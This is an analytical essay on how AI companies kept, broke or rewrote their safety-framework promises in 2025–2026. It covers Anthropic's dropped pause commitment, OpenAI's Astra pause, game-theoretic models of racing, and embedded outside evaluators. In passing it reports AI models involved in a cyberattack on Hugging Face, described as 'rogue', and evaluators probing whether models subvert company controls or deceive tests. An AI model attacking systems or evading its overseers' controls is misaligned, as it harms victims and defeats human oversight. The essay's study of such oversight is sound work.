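Google faced a similar complaint the same month. Its framework calls for new risk tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new tests, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing tests covered it. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety tests on the update, and that it had passed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week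 later, with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. But Google may still have kept its promise if it ran the extra tests before the update, since it had promised to run tests and the dispute was about what it published.

The third dispute followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Two OpenAI models took part, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Several experts argued that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026) asked OpenAI about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. The company did not answer directly, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

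Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had probably crossed the Critical threshold but pointed to a possible argument that they hadn't. The definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe. But that phrase appears in only one of two alternative tests. Under the other, a model counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This describes the incident quite well, though OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the attack was not new enough. The framework doesn't define either term.

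OpenAI partly answered in August. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, and in September it called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so the unreleased model from the July breach had not received that rating. OpenAI explained the Astra rating in detail, reporting that the model had built a working attack on a well-protected browser and had taken full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These results give outsiders at least a concrete example of what OpenAI considers Critical.

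### Promises that changed a release

Astra is also the clearest case of a promise that slowed a model down. Eleven days after OpenAI announced restrictions on it, a large share of the training and testing work was still on hold until it could move to more secure systems. Monitoring the models required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

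OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any part of its development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach and might have slowed down even without a framework. But Astra had played no part in the breach, and OpenAI restricted it the day after evaluating it, for the reason its framework gives and at considerable cost. The simplest explanation is that the framework influenced at least the timing.

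Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 are a second case. Their effect was smaller because they changed how Anthropic released the model without making the company pause. In June 2025 OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology, and it later cited this as a precedent for its handling of Astra.

A list of well-known cases probably makes developers look less reliable than they are, because a missing report is easy to notice. If a developer drops a feature or delays a model by a month to comply with its framework, outsiders may never hear of it. The list can also miss broken promises, since a developer that skips a test has no reason to announce it. Nobody can say what share of promises developers keep without access to internal records.

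On 18 August, while much of the work on Astra was still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it was rewriting the framework behind the pause (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI presented the rewrite as a way to add safeguards during training. Developers can strengthen their promises when they rewrite them, but they have more often weakened them.

### Promises rewritten first

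In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of these documents commitment by commitment, using twelve pairs from seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what triggers a commitment, who must act, or whether the wording is "must" or "may". Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

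That figure leaves out 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. Counting these, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Meta alone added 57 commitments in 2026. But a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a weakened one, since a promise to publish more reports, for example, doesn't replace a promise to pause.

Zhu also checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed each change. For 64% of changes, the account did not identify both the commitment and whether it had become weaker or stronger. If a mention of the general type of commitment is enough, the figure falls to 30%. By the stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

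Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer when it rewrote it. The threshold originally applied to a model that substantially sped up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although Google's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". An outsider could have used data to argue that a model had doubled the earlier pace, but would find it much harder to prove that a model had "substantially" exceeded an unspecified one.

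A weakness of Zhu's method is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification, including of Anthropic's own policies, and no person other than Zhu checked it. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 items, they found somewhat fewer weakenings than Zhu had (77% and 78%, compared with 85%). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but even at the lower figures, weakenings would far outnumber strengthenings.

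Of the three failures, the evidence shows rewriting most often. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, Anthropic most openly in its new policy of February 2026. There are about ten clear breaches, most involving a missing or late document. Vagueness is harder to count because nearly every framework is vague, but it is the main reason the disputes of 2026 ended without an answer.

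A developer may have weakened a promise because it learned that a threshold was badly drawn or that a test measured the wrong thing, rather than to evade it, and Zhu makes no claim about motives. Only a few rewrites can be linked to a particular model. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before Claude Opus 4 had to meet it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the one for cyberattacks when it came out that July. The final framework, published a month later, no longer contained those limits.

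## Why do developers withdraw or weaken a promise to wait?

The main reason Anthropic and OpenAI give is that a rival may not wait. The argument is that a company that stops alone loses money and influence, and someone else builds the dangerous system anyway. Anthropic at first made an exception for this only in an extreme emergency. It later widened the exception, and in February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause.

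### How the exception grew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception because of other developers only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as it could. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic rejected in a footnote the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make its own acceptable.

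A footnote to the October 2024 version came close to reversing that. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

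METR had already suggested a similar clause when it proposed if-then commitments in 2023, as Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on that proposal, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. From 2024, Anthropic's promise depended on its rivals, but the company stated this only in the footnote. In the main text of the May 2025 version, it still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

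Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that future models would need were probably more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic's example was the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop the most capable states and which RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

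Anthropic chose instead to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could do the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require RAND's fourth security level. Anthropic does not promise to reach the level of safety it recommends, but it plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its important development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and regular public reports on risk.

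Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had but changed the starting point for future ones. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar measures, but now starts from a lower level and goes higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. This matters because developers know little about each other. When Anthropic lacks information about its rivals, it may now proceed, whereas the old policy required it to wait.

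### Where Anthropic still promises delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Does it promise delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
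| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can match them |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

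Both promises of delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Neither promise would cover a model that could help experts create a new pathogen but could not speed up AI progress this much. Anthropic does promise protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for that model, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not provide them.

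The appendix contains no promise for what is probably the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has a similar model and weaker safeguards. It also helps little when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors have, which the company expects to happen often. The promise to wait when Anthropic is ahead ends once competitors catch up, and each month of delay gives them time to do so.

In these cases Anthropic must follow a procedure instead. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must explain in a report what it knows about those companies, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This is stricter than the usual procedure, in which company executives only inform those two bodies of their decision.

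#### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026. Two of the changes affect when it has to wait.

In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. In version 3.4, from July, it went a little further, writing that in cases the appendix does not cover, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is better than no statement at all, but nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it, because it includes no specific condition for pausing.

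The other change concerns the definition of a highly capable model. Readers had asked whether "two years of progress in one" meant doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the pace of AI improvement, which is harder to double because it also depends on things like computing power. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This applies even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue.

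That is a reasonable aim for the threshold, but Anthropic made both clarifications itself, and both reduced the number of situations in which it has to delay anything.

Version 3.2, also from April, strengthened outside checks by letting the Trust demand an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which does not trigger a promise of delay.

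### OpenAI's version of the exception

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its own required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

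OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which covered even a competitor that was about to cross a threshold. It also keeps waiting as the default, while Anthropic would now wait only in exceptional cases. The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's is weak, because if a competitor releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet it. The limit on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether a change exceeds that limit.

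### When does it pay to wait?

A simple example from game theory can help test the argument about rivals. Two developers each have an AI model whose safeguards are not ready. Without knowing what the other will do, each decides whether to wait or proceed. The invented numbers below represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, influence and the danger of an accident. Higher numbers are better, and the table is the same for both developers.

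In this version, known as a prisoner's dilemma, going first is very valuable:

| A developer's payoff | If the rival waits | If the rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **Proceed** | 5 | 1 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff by proceeding, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival proceeds. Both developers therefore proceed and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic cites. A promise to wait if the rival waits does not solve it, because once the rival is waiting, the developer can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking its promise, and the rival knows this.

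Now suppose that going first is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the developer fears an accident that would hurt it too, or expects customers to leave after a reckless release. Economists call this version an assurance game:

| A developer's payoff | If the rival waits | If the rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **Proceed** | 2 | 1 |

In this case, each developer prefers to wait if the other does, so neither has a reason to break a conditional promise while the other keeps its own. But each would rather proceed than be the only one waiting, so each will wait only if it is fairly sure the other will too.

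Let *p* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival waiting. Waiting is then worth 3*p* on average, and proceeding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Waiting is better only if 3*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. Two developers who each give the other a 40% chance of waiting will both proceed, although both wanted to wait. If falling behind is worse, with a payoff of −2 instead of 0, each must be more than 75% sure that the other will wait.

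A conditional promise therefore works only in the assurance game, and only if the developers can check each other. At present they mostly can't, because outsiders can see public releases but know little about training and internal deployment. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to learn what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. That makes it hard for Anthropic to get the strong evidence about every competitor that its second promise of delay requires.

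#### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty for going ahead can change the choice. Suppose that a developer that proceeds has a probability *q* of getting caught and then loses *F*. If the rival waits, proceeding is now worth 5 − *qF* on average, while waiting is still worth 3. The developer will wait if 3 > 5 − *qF*, or *qF* > 2. The 2 is what the developer gains by going first, so the general condition is:

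**chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from going first**

If a company could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early and had a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. If the company was certain to get caught, a penalty above $1 billion would be enough. Better inspection can therefore replace larger fines, and it matters most for internal deployment, which is easy to hide.

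With these numbers, a penalty that satisfies the condition also makes waiting the better choice when the rival proceeds, because the developer gains only 1 by proceeding too. But if the penalty applies to only one developer, that developer waits, the other proceeds, and the one that waited ends up with 0. A developer could therefore refuse to follow a rule alone even if it sincerely wants the rule to apply to everyone.

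Breaking a voluntary promise also brings embarrassment and lost trust. But a developer can reduce both by openly changing the promise before having to keep it. People may be angry, as they were with Anthropic, but probably less than if the company had released a dangerous model while its policy still forbade this.

### Is the argument good enough?

Karnofsky defends the new policy partly by pointing to competition, but his most important argument is that the promise to pause made it harder for Anthropic to judge its own models honestly.

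Under the old policy, a model that crossed the next thresholds for weapons or AI research would have needed protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equivalent, such as releasing models only in very limited settings. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Employees who assessed the models therefore knew that an unwelcome finding could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

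This is believable, partly because it is embarrassing for an Anthropic employee to admit. It also follows from the way the policy worked, since Anthropic made the findings itself and an honest one could hurt it. But Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let an independent body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. The pressure also remains, because a finding that a model is highly capable can still oblige Anthropic to delay it.

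Karnofsky also argues that a pause would come too early to persuade anyone. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still could not show whether the risk was low or high. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic paused in the meantime, people would see it as alarmist, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks a proposal that everyone stop is more believable from a company that is winning. He accepts that pausing alone might be right one day, but doesn't think anyone can define in advance when it would be.

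Karnofsky does not accept that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, although Anthropic blames a collective action problem in its own policy. He believes some companies just behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. That could also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gains by proceeding when the other waits. His objection is stronger if those companies would also rather race than have everyone wait. No conditional promise could then persuade them to wait, and only an enforceable rule would stop them. He declined to name the companies, so his claim is hard to check.

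The argument is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A company that stopped for two years while others continued could easily become irrelevant. A pause of a few weeks is less risky. OpenAI held Astra back for that long without asking its competitors to wait too, and it remained one of the leading developers. Anthropic could have dropped only its open-ended promise and kept a firm promise to stop for a limited time, long enough to repair a known weakness or warn the government, but Version 3.0 contains no such limited promise.

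A company that is following others can reasonably argue that it adds little to a risk they have already created, but some company has to build each dangerous system first. If several developers are close together, each can point to the others, and all can cross a threshold believing that they made little difference. Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead addresses this problem only if its lead is large.

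### How others received the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps moved governments to act, and a report admitting that the risk was too high would not have the same effect. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic chose to proceed.

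Williams and Freund had two objections that Anthropic could have met without pausing. They argued that it could have made more firm promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum level of spending or staff for its safety goals, and that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own policies while skipping the new reports. OpenAI's competitor clause is older than the rewrite, so the rewrite cannot explain it, but OpenAI added the clause six months after Anthropic's exception of October 2024.

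Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, and he did not want it to follow a bad rule just because it had promised to. But he objected that people had relied on the promise. He cited Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. According to Habryka, the company used these assurances to answer critics and make working there more acceptable. Habryka also thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it responsible for breaking its word.

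Anthropic's formal defence is that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which is true but doesn't address Habryka's point about what employees told people. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely conceded that point. He wrote that the company's early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgment, including his own. Habryka exempted Karnofsky, whom he remembered as clear and consistent about the policy's limits. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another user disputed this, pointing to Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

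Mowshowitz concluded that outsiders should treat Anthropic's remaining promises as intentions. He expects the company to go ahead with almost any model unless the danger is obvious, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever takes a long and costly pause. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a fixed threshold, which makes someone stop and decide, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

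The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but some signatories want AI to develop faster, so the number does not measure support for a pause.

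In February, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Semafor quoted an executive saying that one-sided promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan added that if all competitors were openly handling catastrophic risks well, Anthropic would do at least as well.

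This explains why Anthropic doesn't want to wait alone, but not why it let people believe for more than two years that it would. In December, Kaplan supported the common limits OpenAI proposed, which is at least consistent with what he said in February. As with any conditional promise, each company would need to be able to check whether the others were keeping to those limits.

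## Can outsiders make a voluntary promise hold?

Outsiders can make breaking a promise riskier for a developer. An evaluator who reads the company's internal records makes a breach harder to hide, and a court can increase the penalty for it. But the developer can still rewrite the promise before breaking it, and only someone with power over the release or the promise's wording can prevent that.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

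Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to offer the service it recommends. But one of the two models in the break-in was unreleased, so a test at release would have come too late.

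In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same month.

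Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators in October, starting with six employees of METR. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto what they publish, but can require them to redact sensitive information. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

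In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report along the lines the review described. With access to internal information, METR could go further in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

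Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's remaining promises of delay take effect at a related threshold, a model that could produce two years of AI progress in one.

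METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them, but readers have to trust its reading of the missing evidence. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

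Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no a month before the arrangement began. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, and METR's report does not change that. But the report weakens the broader claim that METR can't be a useful check, because METR corrected a public impression that Anthropic had left uncorrected.

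### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Two of them published their terms in some detail.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge.

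*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but it acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, so the public will learn nothing from this review about the stage of development that outsiders find hardest to see.

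METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and the comparison seems fair.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
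| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes, with no company veto | Sensitive information, including most of the key evidence in the first report |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | METR publishes | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | Two reports | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements by employees |
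| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | One report | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask for time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix what the assessors find. A delay is sensible when the finding is a security hole, because attackers could use it. But if the finding is that a model is not ready, a delay could mean that the public learns of the finding after the model is released.

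Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

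Neither company's published terms let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. The September White House accord also commits its signatories to using outside auditors or evaluators.

### Employees

A company's staff see more than any outsider, and they see it earlier. They can warn executives, talk to evaluators, go to officials or resign, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its independent review of the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI told Korbak orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with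 METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press.

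OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three mishandled, and no outside body is known to have examined the company's account or the researchers'.

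Outsiders therefore can't tell who is right. But even by OpenAI's account, an employee who works with evaluators can lose his job over a boundary that outsiders can't see. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or to limit auditors' access. OpenAI did not end the work, and signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. The limits on conversations with staff are closer to what the researchers feared, although OpenAI may have planned them anyway. California's whistleblower protections for AI workers wouldn't obviously help someone in Korbak's position, because they cover reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR.

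### Boards, trusts and notice

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025, the committee, unlike the evaluators, can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press that autumn whether it had ever done so.

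Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. It elects directors, who could hold back a model, and it must approve some risk reports. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

Formal power may also fail when someone uses it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Any board that stopped a valuable model would face similar pressure from employees and investors, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a particular safety promise.

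Shareholders have a weaker tool. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A stock market listing would let many more people bring such a case, but they would still have to persuade a court to overrule the directors on a question of judgment.

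A compulsory notice period would be a simpler way to deal with developers rewriting their commitments. If Anthropic had needed to give 30 days' public notice before weakening its policy, the amendment of 14 May 2025, which narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, would have taken effect on 13 June. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, would have had to meet the old standard or wait. OpenAI does roughly the reverse for its companion document, publishing material changes up to 30 days after making them. A notice period would constrain a developer very little unless it wanted to change a rule just before the rule applied. But a developer could repeal the notice rule too, unless a trust, a regulator or a contract protected it.

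### Contracts, liability and insurance

A safety framework is normally a statement to the public, so no particular person can sue to enforce it as a contract. A large customer could make the promise enforceable by writing it into its purchase contract. A bank, for example, might buy a model on condition that the developer does not move the bank to a new version until a named evaluator has reported. The bank could inspect whatever the contract allowed and could refuse the new version or claim damages, but it couldn't stop the developer from selling that version to everyone else.

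Government buyers have a stronger tool in the US False Claims Act, which makes contractors repay up to three times what the government lost through knowingly false claims. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's case that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers. The same approach could work for a promised AI safeguard, but it has not been tested. Governments also may not want the safeguard. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and moved to exclude the company from defence work when it refused.

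Liability works through the threat of damages after someone is hurt. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so they see more than most outsiders, and they can use a company's departure from its own safety policy as evidence of carelessness. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged, among other things, that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to release it before a rival's product. That allegation is about order, but the case arises from one person's death, not the kind of catastrophe that safety frameworks address. Liability deters catastrophes less well because no company could pay the full damages.

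An insurer could make a developer delay a release, without any law, by demanding safeguards before agreeing to cover it. For catastrophic risks, though, the cover is far smaller than the possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. OpenAI's framework concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy would pay at most 0.3% of a $100 billion loss, so the insurer would have little reason to study the risk of losses beyond its limit.

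### Laws against misleading statements

US consumer-protection laws forbid companies from misleading customers about things that matter to them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can demand documents, seek penalties and obtain court orders. States have already sued over chatbot safety under these laws, as Kentucky did against Character.AI in January 2026. Such cases concern products already on sale. Using the same laws against a developer that released a model after promising to hold it back would be new.

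xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, a week after the company published the honesty limit that the model exceeded, would make a good test case. A prosecutor would still have to show that the limit mattered to customers, and answer xAI's defence that it did not apply to coding models.

These laws are much harder to use against a company that honestly changes its mind. A promise is fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it, but a company that meant it, changed its plans and announced the change has probably misled nobody. The FTC found one way around this in 2004, when it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal data, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. Those customers had handed over their data in reliance on the promise. People who took jobs at Anthropic because of its promise to pause might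 say they relied on a promise too, but they are not consumers, and what they gave up is harder to value.

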